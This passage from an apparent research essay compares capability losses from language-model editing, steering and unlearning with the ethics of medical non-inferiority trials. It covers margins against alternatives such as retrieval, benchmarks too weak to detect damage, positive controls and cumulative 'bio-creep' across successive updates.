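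Activation capping could have an uneven effect of this kind. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked where Qwen3-32B's normal state lies in 31 languages. Only the English state stays above a limit calibrated in English, so the cap would shift the model's normal state in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online. They didn't test whether this shift would damage the model's abilities, and it might even make some answers safer. Still, a benchmark showing no loss in English is poor evidence that the cap would be harmless for Swahili speakers.

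An edit can also look better than it is because the developer compares it only with doing nothing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven side effects with equal weight and found that no steering method beat plain prompting on both effect and side effects. If an instruction in the prompt would prevent 25 of the 30 harmful answers with no capability loss, the developer should credit the edit with only the other five, which reduces its margin from 0.3 points to 0.05.

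Instead of imposing a rate, a developer can publish the one at which the edit breaks even. In the worked example, the data ruled out a loss above 2.7 points. If that edit prevented 30 harmful answers per million, it would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a harmful answer is at least 900 times as bad as a spoiled one (0.027/0.00003). Users, regulators and the developer can then argue about that number.

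## No loss without a compensating gain

A developer who weighs a loss against a gain assumes that the gain is impossible without the loss. In medicine, the strictest critics of non-inferiority trials reject such trade-offs altogether. Garattini and Bertele' (2007), in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests*, called on scientists to ban these trials, and a very similar argument can be made about edited models.

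### The case for a ban

Patients in a non-inferiority trial could have had a drug known to work. Some instead get one that may be worse, with no promise of anything in return. Garattini and Bertele' wrote that a drug that passes may still be less effective or less safe, "but not to the extent that is recognized as such".

Garattini also drafted the Italian National Bioethics Committee's *Bioethical Problems in Clinical Experimentation with Noninferiority Plan* (2009), which the committee adopted unanimously. One of its examples is the COMPASS trial, which compared saruplase, a clot-dissolving drug, with streptokinase. The investigators were prepared to call the drugs equivalent even if saruplase caused 50% more deaths, or 35 more than the 70 expected per 1,000 patients. They needed only about 3,000 patients, while three trials that tried to show other drugs were better than streptokinase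 needed over 90,000. The committee thinks companies choose the design because it is cheap and because a failed superiority trial would embarrass them.

It also answers the usual justifications:

- **Some patients don't respond to the old drug.** Then the company should test the new one on those patients and show that it works better for them.
- **The new drug is safer.** Then the trial should be large enough to prove that.
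- **It is easier to take.** Then more patients will take it properly, and their health should improve.
- **It is cheaper.** The committee says this has never happened, and that proving a benefit to the wider population would take much larger and longer studies.

The committee would still allow a non-inferiority trial that also aims to show another advantage that matters more to patients. Ten years later, Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) still held the strict view and complained that such advantages are "claimed though often not proved".

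### The replies

Tuberculosis researchers gave the most practical reply. Nunn, Meredith and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials* that existing drugs cure so many patients that improving the cure rate is almost impossible. A shorter treatment would still be worthwhile, because more patients would finish it, they would spend less time on potentially toxic drugs, and poor countries would save money.

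In a hypothetical case where the standard treatment cures 95% of patients and the shorter one cures 96%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the shorter one is better. If the treatments were equally good, ruling out a loss of five percentage points would take about 300 per group. Patients might never get the shorter treatment if researchers had to run the larger trial first.

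Annoni, Sanchini and Nardini object in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials* (2013) that the critics blame non-inferiority trials for their misuse. People abuse opioid painkillers, but that doesn't make painkillers unethical. Every trial exposes patients to some risk, so whether a trial is ethical depends on whether doctors will learn enough to justify that risk.

Evidence from cancer research partly supports both sides. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* (Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues, 2019) examined 23 trials that measured survival. In nine of them, the new drug was no cheaper, made treatment no easier and did not improve quality of life. Industry alone funded eight of those nine. Yet patients on the new drugs did not die sooner on average. Their pooled death rate was 0.97 times that of the comparison groups (95%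 interval 0.92 to 1.02), although in one trial it was 43% higher.

Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, proposed the more honest name "acceptable-inferiority trials". They would allow such trials even when the outcome measured is death, provided that the treatment's other benefits are proven and large enough and that patients accept the margin. But they found that researchers usually don't plan their trials to prove those benefits statistically. They also warned against margins that are too narrow, which can keep patients on a burdensome treatment they don't need.

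The two sides therefore disagree less than the call for a ban suggests. Both want patients to get something in return, and the critics are right that a company should have to prove the benefit.

### Correcting facts outside the model

The strict view can be applied fairly easily to model editing, although the medical papers don't discuss AI and the editing papers don't cite this debate. On this view, an edit that damages other abilities is unjustified if the developer could make the same change without changing the weights. The objection applies only to releasing the edited model, because running it on a benchmark puts nobody at risk.

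For outdated facts, the obvious alternative is retrieval. The developer stores corrections separately, and when a user asks a question, software finds the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. The weights don't change, and the developer can undo a correction by deleting it.

Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches. The table shows their results, as percentages, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a series of factual edits. Follow-on questions require the model to use the new fact, for example by reversing a relationship.

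| Method | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Unrelated questions | Follow-on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR corrected about twice as many facts as AlphaEdit and lost nothing on unrelated questions. Three of the paper's authors devised SCR, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the gap is very large. SCR's main drawback is speed, because the software has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt, while editing existing weights adds no delay.

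The paper's conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is too strong for its own results. After 100 edits with ROME, scores on reasoning tests had fallen almost to zero, but after 100 with AlphaEdit they were still close to the original model's and sometimes slightly higher.

Retrieval also has limits and may not produce the whole change a developer wants. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) used twelve methods, three of them based on retrieval, to update five models with new findings about cancer treatments. Most methods helped the models answer direct questions about which treatment was better, but none, including retrieval, meaningfully improved open-ended treatment recommendations. Retrieval's shortfall is therefore no reason to accept the damage from edits that fail at the same task.

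The model must also be able to tell reliable documents from unreliable ones. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. The unedited model got 59% right. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to other facts it got 45%, and after 1,000 edits with a gentler method it got 47%, even though its score on a general multiple-choice exam hadn't changed. If a developer edits a model first and adds retrieval later, the edits may make retrieval work less well.

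### Is the damage unavoidable?

If every weight edit must damage something, retrieval will keep its advantage however much editing methods improve. Ren and colleagues' theory suggests that such damage is unavoidable, because a small shift can swamp the signal in directions where a layer's activations hardly vary. But the theory doesn't assume that these weak directions carry anything important, or that edits tend to fall along them. It shows only that any part of an edit that does fall along them will be large compared with the normal signal, so a large disturbance is a warning sign but may do no harm.

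The team's finding that disturbance and damage are linked for ROME and MEMIT, but not for AlphaEdit, doesn't settle the matter either. The reported p-values imply only nine data points per method. Disturbance and damage also tend to grow as edits accumulate, so they could rise together without one causing the other.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, examine the method that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit share. All three use least squares, which looks for a small change to the weights that makes the layer produce the new fact. The change has the form UVᵀ, where V holds the input directions that trigger the edit and U the resulting changes in output. If z is an activation that the edit should leave alone, the layer's output for it changes by

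ΔWz = U(Vᵀz)

This is sure to be zero only when z is perpendicular to every direction in V, and fitting the new fact with a small change does not guarantee that.

The team then added a penalty to ROME for disturbing activations linked to five people or things unrelated to the edit. ROME normally finds an edit in about 25 steps, but with a strong enough penalty, it had not found one after 1,000. They conclude that editing and preservation conflict unless the protected activations all point in the same direction as the edited one.

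That conclusion goes too far, because a layer with thousands of input dimensions can change its output for one activation and keep it fixed for several others, as long as the first is not a linear combination of the others. The edit only has to act along a direction perpendicular to the protected activations. The experiment shows that ROME has trouble finding such an edit, not that none exists. AlphaEdit is designed to find one, but by the team's measurements it protects fewer than 20 directions out of more than 10,000. Better protection may therefore be possible, though protecting everything a model knows would leave few directions free for edits.

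The same paper tests whether a single edit leaves the model's answers less stable. The researchers ask a question in several wordings, sample several answers to each and measure how much the answers vary. In one example, they edited a model to believe that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. When asked about Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry, the edited model falsely claimed that Curry had won a championship with Toronto, although the edit got perfect standard scores. Across three models and three sets of facts, least-squares edits increased the variation by 12% to 86%.

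However, IKE, which only puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt, increased instability by 16% to 79% on one of those models. Part of the instability may therefore come from the clash between the new fact and what the model already learned. The test is useful for finding unstable answers, but it doesn't show that leaving the weights unchanged would prevent them.

### Edits that do little damage

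Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) report more favourable results for single edits in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They changed one fact in a model, measured the effects, then made a second edit to change the fact back. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the typical edit raised perplexity by only 0.008%, and the second edit restored the original fact in 99.9% of cases.

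In 0.4% of cases, though, the model collapsed, which the researchers define as a perplexity above 1,000. The worst edit raised perplexity about 80,000-fold. The collapse rate was still 0.4% after the second edit, so editing a fact back is not a reliable repair. MEMIT caused no collapses in these experiments.

A developer can protect against a rare collapse by testing each edited model and keeping a copy of the original weights. This is one reason to be less strict about edits than about drugs, since patients can't return to the state they were in before a treatment. But the study used two small, old models, and its only measure of general damage was perplexity, which can stay nearly the same when a model loses a particular skill. After the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model favoured the right answer to related questions 75.6% of the time, against 78.4% after the reversal. That suggests some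 local damage, even though perplexity had barely changed.

Where a developer makes the edit matters too. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes selected entries in a memory that the model uses for particular short sequences of words. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score on one of them dropped more. The method leaves most of the network unchanged, but it works only on models with such a memory.

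### A margin that depends on the alternative

Retrieval, prompts and output filters work only while the developer controls the system around the model. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without these fixes. They also leave the weights unchanged, including any knowledge that could help someone build a weapon and any private records that the developer must delete. To remove that material, the developer has to change the weights or train a new model without it, and retraining may be far too expensive. Restoring a saved copy won't repair damaged models that people have already downloaded.

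The acceptable loss also depends on whether users can keep the original model. *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* (Tweed, Quartagno and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a new treatment that doctors offer as an alternative to the old one from a treatment that replaces it. Similarly, if a model update is optional, users who need the lost ability can stay with the original, which is a good reason to accept a larger loss. This reason doesn't apply when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from everyone.

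The strict view is therefore too strong as a ban on all damage, but it does show that comparing an edit only with the unedited model can make the margin too generous. The editing papers offer no formula for this, but the earlier break-even margin, M = w · g, already shrank when an instruction in the prompt could do part of the edit's work. If the alternative also has a capability loss of its own, the margin becomes

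M = Lₐ + w(g − gₐ)

Here w is still the weight of one harmful answer and g the number the edit prevents per answer given, while gₐ is the number the alternative prevents and Lₐ the alternative's capability loss. The margin should never exceed w · g, because the developer can always do nothing. With the earlier figures of 30 harmful answers prevented per million and w = 100, some invented alternatives give these margins:

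| Best alternative | Harmful answers it prevents per million | Its capability loss | Margin for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the weights are public | – | – | 0.3 points |
| Output filter that blocks some good answers | 25 | 0.1 points | 0.15 points |
| Perfect output filter | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the alternative slows the model down, the developer can increase Lₐ by the loss users would accept to avoid the wait. The developer can also run the edited model and the alternative on the same items and test the difference between them directly.

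The margin can even be negative. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, retrieval corrected more facts than AlphaEdit and did less damage. Even if a better version of AlphaEdit did no damage, it would still correct fewer facts, so a developer in that position should choose retrieval unless its extra delay matters a great deal.

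## Would the tests have noticed the damage?

Every way of choosing a margin depends on the test being able to detect a loss. If it can't, even a badly damaged model passes. The standard account of this problem, called a lack of assay sensitivity, is in ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000 that the FDA published in the United States as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001).

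According to the guideline, non-inferiority trials are especially vulnerable because one that lacks assay sensitivity can pass a drug that does nothing, whereas an ordinary trial with the same flaw fails to show that a good drug works. Finding a difference also proves that a trial could detect one, but a successful non-inferiority trial offers no such proof. The evidence has to come both from earlier trials of similar design that regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones and from signs that researchers ran the new trial as carefully as those. The guideline acknowledges that assessing the evidence from earlier trials is partly a matter of judgement, and EFSPI complained that the guideline was too vague about how to interpret assay sensitivity.

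### Drugs that often fail to beat placebo

Trials of antidepressants often fall short on the first point. The guideline lists depression among the conditions in which effective drugs don't regularly beat a placebo. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) reports that only half of the trials companies submitted to the FDA for 12 antidepressants found a statistically significant benefit. Almost all the published reports claimed one, because negative trials went unpublished or were published as positive. Anyone judging assay sensitivity from the published reports would have overestimated it.

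One reason for the failures is that many patients improve on placebo. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* describes a review of 75 trials in which about 30% of patients improved on placebo and 50% on the drug. But the placebo figure ranged from 12.5% to over 50% across trials. In a trial at the top of that range, the drug may add no benefit over placebo, so a sugar pill tested against it could easily look non-inferior.

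Infections that often clear up without treatment, such as sinusitis and bronchitis, cause the same problem. In 2004 the FDA approved the antibiotic telithromycin for pneumonia, bacterial sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, based partly on non-inferiority trials. In February 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, it withdrew approval for sinusitis and bronchitis.

For a model, the equivalent is a benchmark on which the reference model barely beats guessing. If it scores 28% on questions with four options, an edit that wiped out the ability would lower its score by only three points, which a five-point margin would allow.

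### How carelessness helps

Careless work can hide a real difference too. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a trial in which faulty randomisation gives each group a half-and-half mixture of the two drugs. Both groups then do equally well whatever the drugs are like, and the new drug passes. Smaller faults can also mask a difference, such as when patients skip their pills, take other medicines or turn out not to have the disease. A company has much less motive to prevent such mistakes when it hopes to rule out a difference than when it hopes to show a benefit. Imprecise measurements, however, make a pass harder because they widen the confidence interval.

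A script can load the wrong file and test the reference model twice. The measured loss will then be close to zero, so the edit will pass almost any margin. Developers can catch this by testing the target behaviour in the same run. They can also check the flip rate, which should usually be higher than it is between two runs of the reference model.

### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is a popular check for damage because it takes little compute and needs no marked answers. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, show how much damage it can miss. They deliberately damaged Llama-3.1-8B by deleting, in nine of its layers, the 1% of directions in which the weight matrices amplify their input most. The table compares the average drop in score on five reasoning tests with the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

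| Weights changed | Average loss on reasoning | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, choosing which earlier tokens to use | 19.4 points | 0.10 |
| Attention, copying information from those tokens | 11.6 points | 0.08 |
| Blocks that process each token separately | 15.3 points | 0.14 |
| All three | 27.4 points | 0.22 |
| Random changes of matched size | 2.0 points | 0.05 |

All of these models would pass the 10% perplexity limit that Gulati and Wunder used for unlearning, unless the original perplexity was below 2.2, which is far lower than a model of this size achieves on such text.

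A likely explanation is that most words in ordinary text are easy to predict from the few before them. Suppose that 1% of tokens depend on something mentioned much earlier, and that an edit halves the probability the model gives to each of these. The average −log p then rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, and perplexity by 0.7%. In a long calculation, though, a single slip can spoil the answer. A model that gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time solves 74% of problems, but at 94% per step it solves 54%. Shihab and colleagues found more slips of this kind after the deletion, with errors in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or symbol rising by 21 percentage points.

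The damage extended beyond reasoning. After an edit to the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model uses, its accuracy at working out what a word refers to in a long text fell from 73.6% to 61.8%. Its score on a common-sense test fell only from 76.8% to 74.9%. A developer who relied on that test would have found a loss of 1.9 points, just inside a two-point limit.

These deletions are good evidence that a steady perplexity can't rule out severe damage to reasoning. Because they were meant to do harm, they aren't evidence that ordinary edits damage reasoning this badly.

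### Three faults in tests of locality

Researchers who edit a model's facts usually also test locality, that is, whether its answers about other facts stay the same. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds three faults in the usual tests. Its main example is the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common dataset.

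1. The expected answer is often not what the model believed in the first place. The model agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of the questions. On the others, the test can't show whether the edit preserved the model's knowledge.
2. The strictest test accepts only one wording, so "MIT" is wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even on questions where the model agreed with the dataset, it produced the expected wording only 0.5% of the time.
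3. Other tests reward fluent guessing. One supplies the correct answer up to each point and checks whether the model predicts the next token. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are easy to guess whatever the question was. The model scored 40.6% on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it didn't.

The figures in the last pair are almost equal, so the test hardly distinguishes facts the model knows from facts it doesn't. Such a test is unlikely to detect that an edit has destroyed some of the model's knowledge.

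Liu and colleagues checked this by making 2,000 edits at once with the editing method MEMIT and varying the strength of its penalty on changes to other facts 10,000-fold. Results on a sensitive test should get steadily worse as the penalty weakens. The right-hand column shows how often the edited model's most likely next token was the same as before the edit.

| Protection of other facts | Next-token test | Same top token as before |
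|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.5% | 100% |
| Strongest | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| Usual | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| Weakest | 42.9% | 29.4% |

All the edited models scored higher than the original, perhaps because the edits taught them the dataset's answer style. A non-inferiority test on these scores would pass all of them. Another editing method, RLedit, lowered the score by only 1.9 points, although it left the top token unchanged on fewer than 2% of questions. The damage from RLedit did show up in a different test on a second dataset, where the score fell from 89.3% to 49.2%.

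As a replacement, Liu and colleagues propose reporting the share of the k most likely next tokens that remain in the top k after the edit. This measure reacts much more strongly to the protection setting and needs no expected answers. However, like the flip rate, it measures change, whether or not that change is damage. It also covers only the first token after the question, which may differ just because the same answer is worded differently.

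### Ceilings and answer filters

A benchmark can also be too easy to reveal damage. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) had several models turn 635 written business rules into small programs that route customer calls. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5.2 on the same rules, using three scoring methods.

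| What counts as right | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right actions | 95.7% | 98.4% | 2.7 points |
| The right actions with the right details | 80.3% | 86.1% | 5.8 points |
| The right conditions for the actions | 70.1% | 87.2% | 17.1 points |

Both models nearly always pick the right actions, so their scores on that measure can't differ by much. If GPT-4.1 were an edited version of GPT-5.2, a developer who looked only at the first row might conclude that the edit had lowered performance by less than three points.

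A developer who picks the benchmark that needs the fewest items may pick the one least likely to reveal damage. Easy benchmarks need fewer items because an edit tends to flip fewer of their answers. By the earlier formula, a two-point margin requires about 155 items if the edit flips 1% of answers, compared with 1,855 if it flips 12%.

Faulty marking can make a loss look smaller in much the same way. For example, one model's score more than doubled when Singh changed the answer filter. If the higher score is correct, the first filter had counted only 41% of the right answers. If it had missed the same share of an edited model's right answers, a true loss of five points would have looked like a loss of about two.

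Singh also tried five changes to the test settings on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each change flipped between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many answers as compressing the model did, and changing the filter flipped the most. This was a small experiment with one model, but it shows that changing the settings can have as large an effect as the one being studied. A test can also show a loss that isn't there, because the filter may miss more correct answers if an edit changes how the model writes its final answer. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would reveal both problems.

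### Damaging a model on purpose

E10 also offers a remedy. Researchers who want to show that a drug does *not* cause a side effect should normally include another drug that does cause it. If the trial registers the effect of the second drug, which serves as a positive control, it could probably have registered the same effect from the first. This advice suits model editing well, since a capability loss is a side effect. Neither the guideline nor the editing papers turn it into a full procedure for edited models, but one could work like this:

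1. Make several damaged copies of the reference model, with losses that range from small to slightly more than the margin. One way is to take a harmful change ΔW and add only part of it, which gives the weights W + tΔW with t between 0 and 1. Shihab and colleagues had a similar dial, which shrank the strongest directions to 25%, 50% or 75% of their size.
2. Measure each copy's true loss with a larger, separate test and carefully checked marking. Using the planned test for this would only repeat its faults.
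3. Add a copy with t = 0, which should show no loss. Shihab and colleagues likewise accepted a result only if an edit that changes nothing passed its check.
4. Run all the copies through the planned test, with the same items and marking as the real edit.
5. Check that the measured losses match the known ones and that a copy damaged by the full margin fails.

The faulty answer filter shows why this is worth the trouble. Take the earlier setting of 1,000 items, a flip rate of 11%, a three-point margin and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad edit. If the filter misses the same questions for both models, it hides flips as well as losses, and the chances of passing are roughly these:

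| True loss | Sound marking | Filter that records 41% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 89% | 99.8% |
| 3 points | 5% | 84% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% | 41% |

Without the damaged copies, the faulty filter would look like the better choice, because it almost always passes harmless edits. With them, the developer would probably find that it also passes a model damaged by the full margin. One failed copy wouldn't show that the test works, since even the faulty filter would fail a copy at the margin 16% of the time. The measured losses are more informative. Copies that have lost three and five points should show losses close to those values, but with the faulty filter they would show about 1.2 and 2.

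### Random edits and models known to be worse

A random edit of the same size, in the same place, shows how much damage comes from changing the weights at all. Shihab and colleagues made five random edits to match each deletion. Across four models and five reasoning tests, the deletion did more damage than the average random edit in all 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. In a separate check on an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the deletion cut the score on school mathematics from 79.1% to 55.6%, while the random edit left it at 77.8%. The tests could therefore distinguish a harmful edit from a mostly harmless one of the same size. However, a random edit is a poor positive control by itself, because it may cause too little loss for the planned test to detect.

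Random edits can also show that an edit's apparent benefit has nothing to do with its design, which matters when the margin depends on that benefit. Paudel (2026), in *PAWP-TTS*, changed 96 weights in a small speech model whose pauses between words were too short. As intended, the edit lengthened pauses 27 times as much as other sounds. The error rate on Nepali speech was 4.93% with this edit and 4.84% with a random edit to the same 96 weights. The model had been making every kind of sound too short, so lengthening all of them slightly helped at least as much as fixing the pauses. Comparing the edited model only with the original would not have shown this.

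Another check is whether the test rejects a model already known to be worse. Iyer and colleagues did this in their study of business rules, with an equivalence margin of five points. GPT-5.3-chat, using their new method, scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 with an ordinary prompt (90% interval from 2.0 below to 3.6 above) and passed. The best version of GPT-4.1 scored 8.4 points below (interval from 4.9 to 11.8 below) and failed. It would have needed a margin of 12 points to pass.

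Iyer and colleagues reasonably conclude that their test doesn't approve everything. But GPT-4.1 was so far behind that even an insensitive test could have rejected it. If the marking had halved every difference, GPT-4.1 would have appeared 4.2 points behind, with an interval reaching 5.9, and would still have failed. A control with a loss close to five points would have been a more demanding check.

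Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, had a control much closer to the margin. They studied models that send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, and found that five such designs were equivalent within a margin of 0.03 in average −log p, or about 3% in perplexity. A standard design beat the best of the five by 0.033, which put it outside the margin. The measurement could therefore detect a difference of about the size that mattered, but this control showed sensitivity to a gain rather than a loss. The comparison also relied on perplexity, so it can't show that the designs reason equally well.

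### Damage nobody thought to test

A positive control shows only that a test detects the kind of damage the developer built into the damaged copies. If those copies are all worse at arithmetic, the developer doesn't learn whether the test would detect a loss of Swahili. Shihab and colleagues found the loss in following references through a long text only because they had tested for it.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to search more widely for damage without writing new questions. A model turns each token of a question into a list of numbers. They added small random shifts to those numbers and compared the model's internal activations before and after an edit. With no edit, the similarity is 100%. After AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL, it averaged about 68%. The edited model's locality score on ZsRE was 25.9%, slightly above the original's 24.7%, though on another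 standard test it fell from 78.7% to 70.1%.

The shifted inputs may not correspond to anything a person would write, so a change in activations there isn't necessarily a capability loss. A developer could get more practical information by comparing the outputs of the original and edited models on a large sample of real requests, sorted by language and subject. Where the outputs differ unusually often, the developer can write a test to find out whether they have become worse. This comparison can't detect damage to uses missing from the sample, which is a good reason to keep the original model available while people try the edited one.

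## Do tolerated losses add up?

A developer may correct a fact in March, remove a memorised passage in April and make the model's answers more honest in May. If each test compares the new version only with the previous one, no test measures the total loss. If the margin is two points and the model loses one point with each edit, it will have lost ten points after ten edits, although every edit stayed within the margin. This accumulated loss is margin creep, which medical researchers call bio-creep and have worried about for more than twenty years.

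### How a weaker drug can become the standard

Fleming shows that if the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, a trial with 300 patients and a 15-point margin can pass a new drug whose cure rate in the trial was 5.9 percentage points lower. The new drug may then serve as the standard in the next trial. If three drugs in a row were each 5.9 points worse than the one before, the cure rate would fall to about 62%. The third drug would then have no benefit if about 62% of patients recover without treatment.

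Something like this nearly happened with drugs for suspected fungal infections in patients with weakened immune systems. Regulators approved the first drug in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which didn't reliably show a benefit. The second drug matched the first, and both had a success rate of 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the 95% interval for the shortfall ran from 0.1 to 12 points. The FDA's advisers found this evidence inadequate in 2001. With a 15-point margin, voriconazole would have passed, and a company could have tested a fourth drug against it.

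The second drug's success rate had dropped from 49% to 30% between the two trials, partly because researchers had defined persistent fever differently. Adding up the results of separate trials would therefore have given the wrong total loss.

### Simulated chains of trials

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of eleven trials to find out when creep occurs. The first trial compared a good drug with placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug passed if the data, analysed by the synthesis method, showed that it kept at least half of the approved drug's effect. They ran each combination of conditions 1,000 times and counted the series in which at least one ineffective or harmful drug was approved. A drug counted as ineffective if patients on placebo had events, such as deaths, at most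 10% faster than patients on the drug, compared with 50% faster for the first drug.

The table shows the worst result under each set of conditions. An "event" is one patient's death or other bad outcome, and trials with more events give more precise results.

| Conditions | Series with an ineffective drug | Series with a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs work equally well in every trial, 100 events | 6.0% | 1.0% |
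| The same, 500 events | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Share of patients who respond varies at random, 100 events | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Share who respond falls steadily, 100 events | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The same, 500 events | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Share falls, and the analysis treats the old drug's effect as exact | 48% | 36% |

Creep was rare as long as the constancy assumption held, partly because the synthesis method carried the uncertainty of every earlier estimate along the chain, so later drugs had to do better to pass. The last row shows the results without this protection. The main simulations also always used the approved drug with the best estimated effect as the comparator, which makes a steady decline less likely. But picking the comparator that gave a useless drug its best chance of passing made little difference.

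Most of the simulations drew new drugs from a fixed population, so a weak standard didn't make the next candidate weaker. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also ran a simulation closer to model editing, in which they centred the new drugs' effects slightly below that of the current standard while the share of patients who respond fell. In one setting, this raised the share of series with an ineffective drug from zero to 23%, even with the correct analysis. An edit starts from the current model and keeps whatever damage earlier edits have done, so the favourable results in the first two rows give developers little reassurance.

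### The search for creep in real trials

Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, pooled 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. On average, the new treatments did no worse than the standard ones. The risk of a bad outcome on the new treatment was 0.994 times the risk on the standard one (95% interval 0.978 to 1.010). If companies regularly used these trials to get slightly worse treatments approved, that ratio should have been above 1.

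Several losses in a row may not show up in an average, though. Of the 130 new treatments that passed as non-inferior, 42% did slightly worse than the standard in their trial. If results were independent, three successive treatments would all do slightly worse about 7% of the time. Soonawala and colleagues acknowledge that their study gives no evidence for or against creep, and that unpublished failures may have made the new treatments look better.

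Trial registers offer some protection against that bias, because companies list trials there before the results are known. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) tracked down results for 63 registered trials and were surprised that the average effect favoured the new treatments. They concluded that creep was "not imminent, at least on average".

In a later paper, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, the same two researchers, Gladstone and Vach (2014), took the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times to see how often a treatment that passed was truly worse than the standard. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. That figure depends on the assumption that 69% of all new treatments were worse before testing. On average, 52% of those that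 passed were worse. When the researchers instead assumed that half of new treatments were worse, which they acknowledge may be closer to the truth, the share fell to 36%. The tests therefore screen out some inferior treatments but let many through, though "worse" here includes differences too small to matter.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, examined 175 applications for new drugs from 2002 to 2009 in *New Drug Approval* (2010). The FDA had approved 18 of them based on non-inferiority trials, with margins from 5% to 20%. GAO checked how the FDA had assessed the older drugs in these trials, especially where one generation of trials had followed another. It found no evidence of creep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). Eighteen drugs for different diseases can't have formed many long chains, so this is weak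 evidence that long chains are safe.

Medical researchers still take precautions. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on preventing migraine, recommends basing margins at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, rather than its result in a later comparison. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* deals with a similar problem in shortening treatment. If researchers show that eight weeks is non-inferior to ten, and then that six is non-inferior to eight, they may never compare six with ten. The proposed design tests all the lengths in one trial.

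### Updating medical software

The study closest to the editing problem is about medical software that learns from data, such as a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Companies can improve these programs far more often than they can change a drug, and the FDA was considering whether to let them make such changes under a plan approved in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked how an automatic approval rule could avoid creep.

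They start by defining an acceptable update. Suppose the program has several measures of performance, or endpoints, and m_k(f) is model f's score on endpoint k. Replacing f with f′ is acceptable if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k

where ε_k is the margin for that endpoint. No endpoint may get worse by more than its margin, and at least one must get better. In the simulations the endpoints were sensitivity (the share of sick people the program flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), each with a margin of five points.

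This rule does not prevent creep if each version is compared only with the previous one. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable on its own, but together they lower both sensitivity and specificity by 1.25 points.

A company could instead compare every candidate with the first approved model. That blocks the second update in the example, because neither endpoint is better than it was at the start. But this policy lets later updates undo most of an improvement. If sensitivity rises from 70% to 80%, a later update can lower it to 71% and still count as better than the first model.

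Feng and colleagues therefore propose two policies that compare a candidate with *every* version approved so far. The tests run from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. Both policies also limit how often bad updates are approved by chance. If each test had a 5% risk of error, there would be about an even chance of approving at least one of fourteen bad proposals.

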